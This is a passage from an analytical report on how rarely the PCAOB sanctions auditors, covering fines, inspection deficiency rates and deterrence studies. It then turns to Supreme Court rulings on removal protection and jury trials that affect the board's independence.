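A few respondents pay most of the money from fines. In 2024 five of them accounted for nearly 90% of the total, including KPMG's Dutch firm, which paid $25 million after staff cheated on internal training tests. The board fined the other 44 respondents roughly $4 million in total. The median fine on a firm was $60,000.

The largest fines often have little to do with any particular audit. Five firms paid $1 million or more in 2025, and four of those cases involved staff sharing test answers, according to Forman and Karageorge. In the same year, the median fine on a firm was $500,000 where the board alleged only quality-control failures and $60,000 where it alleged only breaches of auditing standards. Part of the difference probably reflects the size of the firms, since large firms can pay more, so the gap alone doesn't show that the board considers cheating on a test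 worse than signing off a bad audit.

Foreign respondents now make up about half of the cases, after the board gained access to firms in China in 2022 and pursued foreign firms in general more actively.

| Year | Auditing actions, US respondents | Auditing actions, foreign respondents | Fines in both ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2021 | 12 | 6 | 1.1 |
| 2022 | 14 | 15 | 10.5 |
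| 2023 | 19 | 18 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | 23 | 17 | 35.5 |
| 2025 | 16 | 17 | 17.6 |

Over its whole history, the board has brought 284 US cases and 123 foreign ones, but foreign respondents paid more than 80% of the fines in 2024 and more than 90% in 2025. US respondents paid about $1.3 million in total in 2025, less than the maximum fine for one negligent act by one firm. The record totals of recent years are therefore a poor measure of how hard the board punishes the American firms that audit most American companies.

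Fines are also a poor guide to what happens to individual accountants. The median fine on a person over the board's history is zero, but in 2025 the board barred 11 of the 12 individuals it sanctioned, three of them permanently. Thomson Reuters' *What Are the Consequences of Auditors Subject to Regulatory Enforcement Actions* describes a study of 465 auditors sanctioned by the SEC or the board. Most paid no fine, and most were suspended from working on public companies. Between 40% and 73% left their firms, compared with 95% of corporate managers in similar trouble. A large firm can apparently find other work for a partner who isn't allowed to sign audits.

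### How many audits inspectors find deficient

The number of sanctions looks small beside the number of audits that the board's inspectors criticize. The usual measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" finding, which means the inspectors believe the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. Fortune (2024) reported that inspectors found errors in 40% of the audits they reviewed for 2022. The four largest firms do better than average. Their combined rate was 26% for the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% for 2024 and 8% for 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

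These rates do not describe audits in general. Inspectors look at as few as 2% of the audits that the annually inspected US firms perform, according to George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025), and they tend to pick risky ones. They also don't try to find every fault in the audits they open, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. The true number of deficient audits could therefore be well above the number the board reports, even though the true rate is probably below 40%.

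The rates also depend on how strict the inspectors are. The board reported in October 2026 that audit quality had improved again in 2025 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). George Kramer, who spent twelve years as a lawyer for the board and wrote the CLS Blue Sky Blog article, doubts that quality can explain the whole drop to 8%. The earlier trend pointed to somewhere between 14% and 17%. If he is right, comparing sanctions with deficiencies will make the board look tougher from now on simply because it reports fewer deficiencies.

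### The Project On Government Oversight's comparison

The best-known attempt to compare the two numbers is *How an Agency You've Never Heard of Is Leaving the Economy at Risk*, published in 2019 by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington. POGO read the board's inspection reports on the US arms of the four largest firms from 2003 onward and counted each audit in which the inspectors had decided that the firm lacked the evidence for its opinion on the company's accounts, its internal controls or both. It then compared this total with the board's published cases.

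| POGO's count for the four largest US firms, 2003 to 2019 | |
|---|---|
| Audits the inspectors found seriously deficient | 808 |
| Disciplinary cases against the firms or their staff | 18 |
| Audits in those cases | 21 |
| Fines on the firms | $6.5 million |
| Fines on individuals | $410,000 |
| Fines possible at $2 million an audit | $1.6 billion |

The board punished someone over roughly one audit for every 38 its inspectors faulted, and collected less than half a percent of the possible fines.

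POGO's $1.6 billion is unrealistic as a target because it assumes that the board could have proved every finding and imposed the maximum fine for ordinary negligence each time. POGO acknowledged that not every breach deserves the maximum, but pointed out that the gap would still be large at an average fine of $50,000. Fines at that average would have totaled about $40 million, six times what the firms paid. In one respect POGO understated the potential fines, because it counted an audit once even if the inspectors had found several failures in it.

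POGO asked the board about its closed cases, since they might have explained the gap. Torrie Matous, the board's spokeswoman, said that as of August 9, 2019, the board had four undisclosed cases with charges against three firms and five individuals. Even if all four had involved the largest firms, they would hardly have changed the result. Her answer suggests that the board can publish the number of pending charges without breaking the secrecy law.

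POGO also checked the SEC's cases and found 35 more audits. Together with the board's 21, that makes at most 56, or 7% of the 808. Some of the SEC's cases may have been about audits the inspectors never saw.

Replying for the board, Matous told Reuters that POGO gave the impression that enforcement was the board's "sole means" of doing its job (Johnson, 2019, *U.S. audit regulator levied only $6.5 million in fines in 16 years*). She told POGO that many deficiencies were not serious enough for a case, and that the board had to choose its cases because its resources were limited. James Doty, the board's chair until January 2018, said the enforcement staff had looked for egregious failures that they could prove and that other auditors could learn from. Lewis Ferguson, a former board member, thought the fines worked because of "the humiliation" more than the money.

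Not all the board's early members agreed. Kayla Gillan, an original member, asked what incentive firms had to avoid errors if nothing happened when they made them. Nell Minow, a corporate-governance adviser who had sat on one of the board's advisory panels, said the purpose was better audits and not more fines, but still found the gap "very disturbing".

### Why a deficient audit often goes unpunished

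An inspection finding is an opinion that nobody has tested at a hearing. The board warns in its reports that references to violations are not conclusive findings for the purpose of legal liability. Firms can respond to a draft, but they cannot call witnesses or question the inspectors in front of a hearing officer, and some findings would be rejected if they could. Deloitte wrote to the board in 2009 that "reasonable and highly competent professionals may differ" about how much testing is enough, which is surely true for difficult estimates.

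A finding also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Suppose an auditor should have checked forty invoices but checked only ten. The inspectors will say that the auditor lacked evidence for the revenue figure, but the figure may be right, and the auditor can still check the other thirty. Many people would think it sensible to have the auditor correct a first lapse of that kind, and would think a public sanction excessive.

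Neither point legally prevents punishment. Auditing standards require enough evidence, so an auditor who signs off without it has broken them whether or not the accounts are right. The board does punish such cases. Only one of its 33 auditing actions in 2025 referred to a company correcting its accounts, according to Cornerstone Research. The 2002 law tells the board to investigate or discipline a violation found in an inspection "if appropriate", so whether a deficient audit leads to a sanction is mostly up to the board. Outsiders cannot review that choice because the board does not explain the cases it declines to bring.

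Outcomes can be lenient even when the accounts were wrong, as in one case that POGO examined. Deloitte audited Jack Henry, a banking software company that had booked revenue too early. The company later cut its reported revenue for 2012 to 2014 by $68.1 million. Inspectors had found similar problems in an audit of its 2004 accounts, and the board said Deloitte had not properly dealt with them. In 2018 Deloitte settled for $500,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Jack Henry had paid Deloitte $1.8 million in audit fees for the three years, plus $2 million for related work.

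### Whether sanctions make other auditors more careful

A small number of sanctions might be enough to deter bad audits if other auditors took notice. Lamoreaux, Mowchan and Zhang tested this in *Does Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Regulatory Enforcement Deter Low-Quality Audits?* (2023). They collected every enforcement action on the board's website from 2005 to 2015 and noted the firm, the penalty and the location of the office. They then looked at auditors the board had not sanctioned. They counted an audit as bad if it led to a restatement, meaning that the client later had to correct accounts the auditor had approved.

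Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in two groups. In an invented example, the board punishes a small firm in Denver. Before the case, 10% of the clients of other small Denver firms had to restate their accounts, and afterwards 7% did. Over the same years, the rate for clients of small firms in cities without a case fell from 10% to 9%. The rate fell by three percentage points in Denver and one elsewhere, so the researchers would attribute the two-point difference to the case. The estimate is sound only if Denver's rate would have fallen by the same one point without the case.

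The researchers found deterrence only in some cases. Small firms improved after the board sanctioned another small firm in the same metropolitan area. Offices of large firms did not react to local cases but improved after the board sanctioned another office of their own firm. Michael Mowchan told Walker in *On Closer Inspection* that the response was stronger when a case received more press coverage. A separate test examined the first time the board revoked a registration in a local market, and the effect was stronger for firms closer to the sanctioned one.

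Mowchan thought these results answer the board's critics "to some extent", which seems fair. But neither the paper's abstract nor his account of it gives the size of the improvement, so readers can see the direction of the effect but cannot weigh the benefit against the cost. The board had finished only 106 auditing actions by the end of 2015, most of them with small fines or none. Counting restatements also misses bad audits in which nobody ever finds an error. And if the board's existence makes every auditor in the country somewhat more careful, the comparison group improves too, and the method cannot detect that shared improvement.

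The role of the press fits Modesti's point that auditors cannot learn from a case they have never heard of. If proceedings were open, any deterrent effect could start years earlier. The board's published cases cannot show whether a charge would deter as well as a proven violation.

A second study, Guo's *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement against audit firms' exam cheating scandals*, examined larger penalties. It covered eight exam-cheating cases brought by the board, the SEC or two Canadian bodies, including the SEC's $50 million fine on KPMG's US firm. Guo measured how often auditors gave US-listed companies adverse opinions on their internal controls from 2004 to 2023. Clients dislike these opinions, so an auditor who fears losing clients may avoid giving them. For each sanctioned firm, Guo compared the years before and after the sanction with the same years at firms that no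 regulator had yet sanctioned for cheating.

After a sanction, the firms gave more adverse opinions. Those opinions went to companies that later restated their accounts, which suggests that the auditors had become better at finding real problems, not just more cautious. The firms also charged higher fees and lost more clients. Other auditors in the same country improved too, but members of the same international network in other countries did not.

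There are only eight cases, and the SEC imposed the largest fines. Regulators also ordered some of these firms to tighten their compliance, so the added supervision may have had more effect than the fines. *The Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Sanctions* (2025), a doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong about the four largest firms, found that sanctions on a partner had more effect inside that partner's office, while sanctions on an office led to broader improvement in the firm's other offices.

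### Weak enforcement, supervision or bargaining

The simplest explanation for the low count is that the board has chosen not to punish much. The recent rise in fines supports this, since they went from $1.1 million in 2021 to $35.5 million in 2024 under new leaders but the same statute. New access to Chinese firms explains some of that increase, but hardly all of it. The board's treatment of KPMG's US firm is further evidence. Inspectors found 26 of the 52 KPMG audits they examined in 2017 seriously deficient, the worst result among the four largest firms, yet as of August 2019 the board had never fined the firm.

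The board's defenders would say that it was supervising firms instead. According to Gillan, William McDonough, who led the board in its early years, had come from the Federal Reserve and preferred its approach to banks, which was to work with them until they improved and use enforcement as a last resort. Some evidence suggests that this kind of oversight works without fines. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the board's inspections began. Presumably they trusted the numbers more. An unfavorable inspection report can also lead clients to leave a small firm. A researcher named Daugherty told Compliance Week that firms with deficient reports were more likely to lose public company clients, and that only 12% of the companies that switched went to another firm with a deficient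 report. Large firms may be less affected, since earlier research that Guo cites found no loss of market share among US auditors after bad reports.

The timing of changes in deficiency rates does not support the idea that supervision alone was enough. If inspectors had been quietly correcting faults, the rates should have fallen during the long period of few sanctions. *Botched Audits*, POGO's companion article, gives the latest rates at the time as 20% for Deloitte, 23.6% for PwC, 27.3% for Ernst & Young and 50% for KPMG, each higher than the earliest rate POGO could calculate for that firm. Board member Kathleen Hamm said in 2018 that the largest firms' rates had stayed roughly the same for several years and were unacceptably high. The clear improvement came in the 2024 and 2025 inspections, after fines had risen sharply. This timing is weak evidence, because inspectors may have become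 stricter in the early years and more lenient recently.

Legal limits explain very little about why the fines are so small. The median fine on a firm in 2025 was $175,000, about 5% of the maximum for one negligent act. In 2013 the board found that Deloitte had let a suspended accountant do work he was barred from, and that the conduct met the conditions for the highest fines, for which the limit was then at least $15 million per violation. The board settled for $2 million.

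Bargaining probably explains more. Nearly all sanctions are settlements, and the largest firms could put "almost infinite resources" into a defense, as Ferguson told POGO, while small firms settled because they could not afford a long investigation. The board also reduces penalties for firms that cooperate, as it did for six firms in 2025, but does not disclose by how much. A similar imbalance may exist at the SEC. *The SEC's Enforcement Record against Auditors* (Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal, 2018) found that the SEC was less likely to name a large audit firm than a small one in a fraud case, even after allowing for how serious the fraud was.

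Yet the SEC has collected far more money from the same large firms. Forman and Karageorge count seven fines of $10 million or more that the two regulators imposed on auditors from 2018 to 2025. Six came from the SEC, including one of $100 million. From 2018 to 2021 the SEC brought 39% of the cases and imposed 93% of the fines. Ferguson attributed this to the SEC often insisting on leading the most important cases. If so, the board's count was never meant to include them. Secrecy may also play a part, because the SEC can threaten a firm with a public charge and the board cannot. Nobody has tested whether secrecy matters, and the two explanations could both be true.

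The division of labor with the SEC is now a weaker excuse for the board's few sanctions. In 2025 the SEC brought only two cases against auditors and fined them $230,000, so it punished few of the failures that the board left alone. Lawsuits can still be expensive for a firm. In 2019 PwC paid the federal deposit insurer $335 million over its audits of Colonial, about three times the total penalties the board has imposed on auditors in its history. POGO found no public record of any PCAOB case about those audits.

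### The figures for 2026

Full-year counts for 2026 are not yet available. In February, Forman and Karageorge predicted that the board would return to its pace of 2018 to 2021, with about 23 cases of all kinds and $1.5 million in fines.

A mass revocation in November could distort the count. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* that the board moved to strip 97 firms of their registration, the largest mass revocation in its history. That is more firms than the board sanctioned in all its auditing actions from 2022 to 2024. It could not have investigated 97 sets of bad audits at once, so most of these firms had probably stopped filing reports or paying fees. Adding them to the yearly series would make a clean-up of the register look like a record year for enforcement.

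Bramwell (2026) reported in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* that the board also divided its enforcement staff into five units that month. One will deal with the global network firms and another with firms outside those networks. The others cover international cases, strategic risk and "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. If the board publishes results for each unit, outsiders will more easily see how often it punishes the largest firms.

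## What the courts allow Congress to protect

PCAOB board members, who decide how often the regulator punishes auditors, have had no job security since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling in a case brought by a small accounting firm. Two rulings in June 2026 changed the law on dismissals again. Accountants facing discipline have been using a 2024 ruling on jury trials to challenge the board's closed proceedings.

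### A Nevada firm sues the board

Beckstead and Watts, a Nevada accounting firm, received a critical inspection report from the PCAOB, which then opened a formal investigation. The firm and a nonprofit it belonged to, the Free Enterprise Fund, sued the board. They argued that the board used government power without answering to the President, and they asked the court to stop it from using that power at all. They did not object to any particular auditing standard.

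A trial judge and an appeals court upheld the board. Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the ruling in Mark Laccetti's case, dissented in the appeals court. The Supreme Court then agreed with the firm on its main point, by five votes to four, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010).

The government had argued that the firm should first go to the SEC. But the investigation produced no sanction, so the firm had nothing to appeal, and the law does not let a firm challenge an inspection report in court. The government's lawyers suggested that the firm could ignore a demand for documents and then appeal the punishment. The Court refused to make anyone "bet the farm" to test a law. Accountants who sue the board today rely on this part of the ruling because it lets them take some constitutional objections straight to a federal judge.

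### Why two layers were too many

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the President but contains no rule about dismissing officials, so the courts have had to work one out. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a President could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it let Congress protect the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, from dismissal without a good reason. The Court has also let Congress limit the dismissal of some "inferior officers", who work under a superior other than the President and may be appointed by a department head. These have included a naval cadet-engineer and a special prosecutor who investigated senior officials.

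Each of those officials had one layer of protection, but PCAOB members appeared to have two. The SEC could dismiss them only for the serious faults listed in Sarbanes-Oxley, and everyone in the case accepted that the President could dismiss an SEC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, thought the second layer broke the link between the board and the voters. Suppose a President concludes that a board member is ignoring a wave of bad audits. If the SEC can dismiss the member freely, the President can blame the commissioners for keeping him. But if the SEC needs a legal reason, the commissioners can reply that the member's conduct does not meet the standard. They are then responsible only for that judgment, and the President cannot dismiss them for it unless it is unreasonable enough to count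 as neglect or malfeasance. Roberts described the result as "a President who is not responsible for the Board". At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not concede that even five layers would be too many.

Roberts also thought the standard for dismissing a board member was unusually strict. For example, the SEC could not have dismissed a member for cheating on his taxes.

The board's defenders answered that the SEC already controlled the board's rules, budget and sanctions, so it had little need to control the members too. Roberts replied that the SEC cannot properly supervise individual members "if it must destroy the Board in order to fix it". He added that the SEC had no effective power to start, stop or change a particular investigation.

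### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the second layer made almost no difference to the President. He set out the four possible combinations of what the President and the SEC might want.

| The President wants the member | The SEC wants the member | Effect of the board's protection, according to Breyer |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | None |
| Dismissed | Dismissed | Neither gets their way without cause |
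| Dismissed | Kept | None, because the SEC can refuse anyway |
| Kept | Dismissed | Helps the President |

Roberts thought the third case was the important one, because the protection gave the SEC an excuse for keeping a member. Breyer answered that commissioners who were themselves protected from removal did not need an excuse, which seems right. But he gave too little weight to the second case, in which the President and the SEC both dislike a member's policies and only the board's protection can keep that member in office. This case has since become familiar, as new administrations have repeatedly replaced the board's leaders through the SEC.

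Breyer also thought Congress had good reasons for the protection. The board's members judge disciplinary cases, and the Court had long allowed Congress to protect officials who do that. The members are also technical experts in a field where Congress wanted decisions free from party politics. Breyer argued that a government can sometimes achieve more by limiting its own freedom, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

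Breyer worried about how far the ruling would reach in practice. He counted 573 senior officials in other agencies who also had two layers of protection, and 1,584 administrative law judges, who decide disputes inside agencies, in a similar position. Roberts left their status for later cases. He distinguished the judges partly because many only decide cases, while board members also make policy and enforce it. Breyer objected that the board decides cases too.

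### What the ruling left in place

The firm had wanted the Court to stop the board's work, but Roberts struck down only the limits on dismissing its members. He saw no sign that Congress would have preferred no board to one whose members the SEC could fire. The board therefore kept inspecting and punishing firms, though its members had lost their job security. The firm got a declaration that only an agency accountable to the executive branch could enforce the rules against it.

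In the same case, the firm also argued that PCAOB members were "principal officers", like the heads of agencies, whom the President must nominate and the Senate must confirm. The Court classed them as inferior officers, partly because the SEC could now dismiss them at will. The SEC could therefore go on appointing them.

Roberts mentioned other repairs that only Congress could make, such as letting the President dismiss the members directly or reducing the board to a panel that only recommends action. Congress has adopted neither.

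### The protection the SEC never had on paper

Breyer's most awkward point for the majority was that the law creating the SEC does not limit the president's power to dismiss its commissioners. He doubted that this was an oversight. Congress created the SEC in 1934, after *Myers* had made such limits look unconstitutional and before *Humphrey's Executor* allowed them. A month after *Humphrey's Executor*, Congress created the National Labor Relations Board and limited the president's power to dismiss its members.

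If the President could dismiss SEC commissioners at will, PCAOB members had only one layer of protection from removal, and the 2002 law was valid under the majority's own reasoning. Roberts avoided this problem by relying on the parties' agreement that the commissioners were protected. Breyer knew of no other case in which the Court had made a law defective by assumption and then struck it down for that defect.

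The criticism is fair, but the assumption had some basis. The government and the board had both accepted it, and Presidents had long treated the SEC as independent. Breyer himself wrote that tradition could make firing a commissioner politically damaging. PCAOB members lost their protection from removal because the Supreme Court assumed that SEC commissioners had a protection Congress never wrote into law. Sixteen years later, in a separate opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch listed the SEC among agencies without formal protection in their statutes.

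### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them would be "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of the neglect or misconduct that the FTC's statute required for removal. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*.

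On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the President by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision. That decision rested on describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Roberts, again writing for the majority, rejected the description. An agency that carries out a law against private parties uses executive power, he wrote, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases in its own hearings and sues companies in federal court. Roberts considered all three executive, so he concluded that the President must be able to dismiss the people who do this work.

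Roberts relied heavily on a debate in the First Congress in 1789, when James Madison argued that the power to dismiss officials belonged to the President and that Congress could not reduce it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had joined Breyer's dissent in 2010, wrote for the three dissenters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she found the early history far more divided than the majority did. She also argued that the ruling upset more than a century of practice, dating to the first independent commission in 1887.

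The FTC was the only agency before the Court. But the SEC also makes rules, holds its own hearings and sues in federal court, so its commissioners could hardly claim protection from removal now, even if courts once assumed they had it. The PCAOB's work also looks executive under the same test, because it decides cases and writes rules for private firms, although the SEC must approve those rules.

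Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress had given agencies power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it expected them to be independent. The agencies still judge disputes in-house, he wrote, but "now the house is white". His warning also applies to audit regulation, because an accountant who appeals a PCAOB sanction goes first to SEC commissioners whom the President can fire.

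### *Trump v. Cook* and the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court ruled against the President in a case about his attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The law lets him remove a governor only for cause. The Court held by five votes to four that this protection is constitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

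A trial judge had ordered that Cook stay in office while her case continued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. The Court refused because the President had given her neither proper notice of his reason for firing her nor a chance to answer it, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Roberts wrote this opinion too, and he and Kavanaugh were the only justices in the majority in both cases.

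The exception for the Federal Reserve rests on history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, influenced monetary policy without being fully under the President's control. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) describes the surviving protection as narrow and notes that justices on both sides saw unanswered questions about how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while it has that protection.

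The PCAOB would have trouble fitting this exception because it has no early American predecessor. In 2010 Breyer argued that financial regulation in general especially needs independence, but the 2026 majority accepted a much narrower point about monetary policy.

### Could Congress protect the board's members again?

*Slaughter* seems to have removed the problem that the Court found in 2010. If the President can dismiss SEC commissioners at will, a new law protecting PCAOB members would create only one layer of protection against removal. Roberts wrote in 2010 that the earlier, valid arrangements left the decision about cause to the President "or a subordinate he could remove at will", and SEC commissioners now appear to be such subordinates.

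A dismissed board member could argue that the old protection is valid again, because its text is still in the U.S. Code and the reason for striking it down no longer applies. A trial judge would probably feel bound by the 2010 judgment, so the member would have to persuade the Supreme Court.

A new law would still face serious objections. The Congressional Research Service recounts that, in the years before *Slaughter*, the Court had narrowed the exception for inferior officers to those with "limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". PCAOB members do not fit that description because they write national auditing standards and run a large organization.

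The Court in *Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress can protect officers like PCAOB board members from removal, and its opinion contains hints both ways. Roberts quoted Madison's view that "the lowest officers, the middle grade, and the highest" should all depend on the President, which leaves little room for any protection. But he also quoted Justice Joseph Story, whose account of the 1789 debate set aside offices where Congress can choose who makes the appointment, as it can for PCAOB seats. The Court also left open whether the President can personally fire an inferior officer whom a department head appointed. If he can, limits on the SEC's power to dismiss board members would not stop him from dismissing them.

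Protection might also turn the board's members into principal officers. The 2010 ruling classed them as inferior officers partly because the SEC could fire them at will. A court might decide that members with secure jobs no longer have a real superior. The President would then have to appoint them with the Senate's consent, and *Slaughter* would let him dismiss them at will. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the SEC more say over individual cases, such as by requiring its approval for every charge, but that would remove much of the independence the protection was meant to provide.

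Congress would probably have a better chance of protecting the board's hearing officers, who judge cases but do not set policy. The Court did not rule on administrative law judges in 2010, and in 2026 it left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialized bodies such as the Tax Court. Protection for hearing officers is still uncertain, because the 2026 majority also described the FTC's in-house judging as executive power.

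### Would protection matter if the SEC follows the President?

Protecting board members from dismissal would matter more now than it did in 2010. The third row of Breyer's table covers the case where the President wants a board member dismissed and the SEC refuses. Breyer thought the board's own protection made no difference there, because the commissioners could refuse without losing their jobs. The President can now replace commissioners who refuse, so the member would need protection of her own.

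If Congress passed such a law and the courts upheld it, the SEC would have to prove misconduct at a hearing before removing a board member, and a court could review the decision. Today, if a new President wanted lighter audit regulation and his SEC agreed, the SEC could replace all five members at once. Under the new law, a disagreement about policy would not be enough to remove them, as the government accepted in 2010. Cook's case shows that a court may keep an official in her job when the President skips the required steps.

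The SEC could still get most of what it wanted by controlling the board's budget, standards and sanctions, and by filling seats as terms expired. The protection would therefore slow policy changes but not prevent them. It would help members most in individual cases, where they could vote to charge a well-connected firm without risking immediate removal.

Congress has other tools that do not depend on job security. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. The Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. But quorum and supermajority rules can also paralyze an agency, which would suit a President who wants less regulation. A fixed duty may work better for audit regulation. The statutory inspection schedule, for example, binds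 whoever sits on the board, although the SEC would still control the inspection budget.

### Jury trials after *SEC v. Jarkesy*

Respondents in disciplinary cases usually care more about who judges the charges than about who can fire the board's members. Their main precedent is *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of fraud, tried him before one of its own judges and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", the kind of case that English law courts heard when the United States was founded. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Jarkesy had been entitled to a jury because the penalty was meant to punish him, as damages in those courts sometimes were, and the charge closely resembled ordinary fraud.

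The SEC had relied on the "public rights" exception, which lets Congress send some disputes with the government to an agency instead of a court. The Court decided that the exception did not apply. Covino and Reimer (2025) write in *PCAOB faces constitutional showdown after Jarkesy* that the SEC can no longer impose civil penalties without giving respondents the option of a jury in federal court. The two lawyers, who represent a client in a dispute with the PCAOB, see an unmistakable parallel with the PCAOB's cases.

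The parallel is strong for fines, since the board can fine a firm millions of dollars after a hearing before its own officer. Its strength may depend on the charge. A claim that an auditor carelessly approved false revenue resembles an ordinary negligence suit, but a charge of refusing to cooperate with a PCAOB investigation has no obvious equivalent in eighteenth-century law. The board could also compare its auditing standards to workplace safety rules, because in 1977 the Court allowed an agency to impose penalties under such rules without a jury. *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision, though Justice Gorsuch has criticized it.

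Suspensions and bars are much harder to challenge. In January 2026 Christopher Cooper, a federal judge in Washington, ruled against Michael and David Sztrom, whom the SEC wanted to ban for life from the investment advice industry. Cooper held that *Jarkesy* limits in-house fines but does not prevent an agency from imposing industry bars, according to DLA Piper's *SEC industry bars post-Jarkesy* (2026). The Sztroms also objected that the SEC investigates, charges and judges the same people. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that an earlier appeals court decision allowing that combination ruled out their claim.

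The Sztrom case differs from the PCAOB's because the SEC had already sued the Sztroms in federal court and settled, so its own hearing was a follow-up, whereas the board's hearing comes first. Another judge in the same court could also disagree with Cooper. But if his reasoning holds, the board would keep the sanction that individual accountants fear most even if respondents won. Firms would gain more than individuals from such a victory, since they pay most of the money collected in fines.

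If firms won the right to a jury when the board seeks fines, some cases would also become public. Jury trials in federal court are normally open, so a firm that insisted on a jury would lose the secrecy that Congress gave it. Some firms might prefer a closed hearing and a fine to a public trial. Sarbanes-Oxley gives the board no way to seek fines from a jury, so Congress would have to create one or the SEC would have to bring those cases itself.

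### The lawsuits against the board

Three respondents have sued as John Doe or John Doe Corp. to stop the board's proceedings. Flook, in *After Jarkesy, three auditor suits test the PCAOB's enforcement powers*, called the suits the most concerted attack in years on the board's power to enforce its rules. In August 2024, six weeks after *Jarkesy*, one accountant filed a revised complaint against the board and its five members. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) argues that his "secret disciplinary proceeding" is unconstitutional.

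The plaintiffs' arguments go well beyond juries. King & Spalding's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Denial of Pseudonymity in Constitutional Challenge* (2026) lists objections to the board's funding, the appointment of its officers, their protection from dismissal, and its system for judging cases. Board members have had no such protection since 2010, so the objection about dismissal presumably concerns officials below them, such as hearing officers.

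The funding argument looks weak. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which bypasses yearly appropriations, and in 2025 it upheld a telephone fee that a private nonprofit helps to run. The dismissal argument has more support in recent case law, but winning it may not help a respondent much. Beckstead and Watts won on that point, and the board kept all its powers. A court could similarly make a hearing officer easier to fire and let the case continue. The jury argument is a greater threat to the board because it challenges the hearing itself.

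Whether these claims belong in court at this stage is also in dispute. In an earlier Doe case, the board argued that a complaint about its conduct in a particular proceeding must go first to the SEC and then to an appeals court, according to the Jim Hamilton Blog's *PCAOB defends enforcement review* (2023). It distinguished such a complaint from a challenge to the board's whole design, like the one in 2010. The distinction matters to respondents because a claim that must go to the SEC first may be delayed for years, as Laccetti's was.

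One of the three suits is over, since John Doe Corp. settled its disciplinary case in September 2025 and cannot bring the same claims again. The two accountants asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in the same month, and the board has also asked for it. The court does not appear to have published a decision on either request. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Seeks to Stop Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's Unlawful Prosecutions* (2025) accuses the board of "secret prosecutions" that threaten its clients' livelihoods.

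In the latest known ruling in these suits, on June 9, 2026, the appeals court decided only the question of anonymity, refusing to let one accountant use a pseudonym. He can pursue his constitutional claims under his own name, which would reveal the charge that the closed proceeding has kept private, or he can drop them and stay in the board's system. Covino and Reimer describe a separate PCAOB matter that raises similar arguments, in which the hearing had already been postponed twice, from November 2025 to May 2026. Both accountants requested summary judgment nine months before *Slaughter*, so any judge who decides those requests will have to work out what that ruling means for the board with little help from the original briefs.

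## What followed when boards were replaced and budgets cut

SEC chairs Jay Clayton, Gary Gensler and Paul Atkins each replaced the PCAOB's leaders, Clayton in 2017, Gensler in 2021, and Atkins in 2025 and 2026. President Trump, a Republican, chose Clayton and Atkins, and President Biden, a Democrat, chose Gensler. The board punished fewer auditors after the changes under Clayton, more after those under Gensler, and fewer again after those under Atkins. That pattern is consistent with political control, but court rulings and the slow pace of cases may explain part of it.

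### Three changes of leadership

Clayton named five new members in December 2017, with William Duhnke as chair. According to Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* (2025), he did not need to dismiss anyone because he could fill seats whose terms had expired. Members stay on until the SEC chooses a successor, so five staggered seats could open at once only if the SEC had put off filling those that came up earlier. Staggered terms therefore protect the board only if the SEC fills seats on schedule.

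The old board also had a serious leak. In January 2018 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged former PCAOB employees and KPMG partners over a scheme to give the firm confidential lists of audits the board planned to inspect, so that KPMG could review them again before the inspectors arrived. KPMG had disclosed the leak in April 2017, so Clayton had a reason to want new managers regardless of his views on enforcement.

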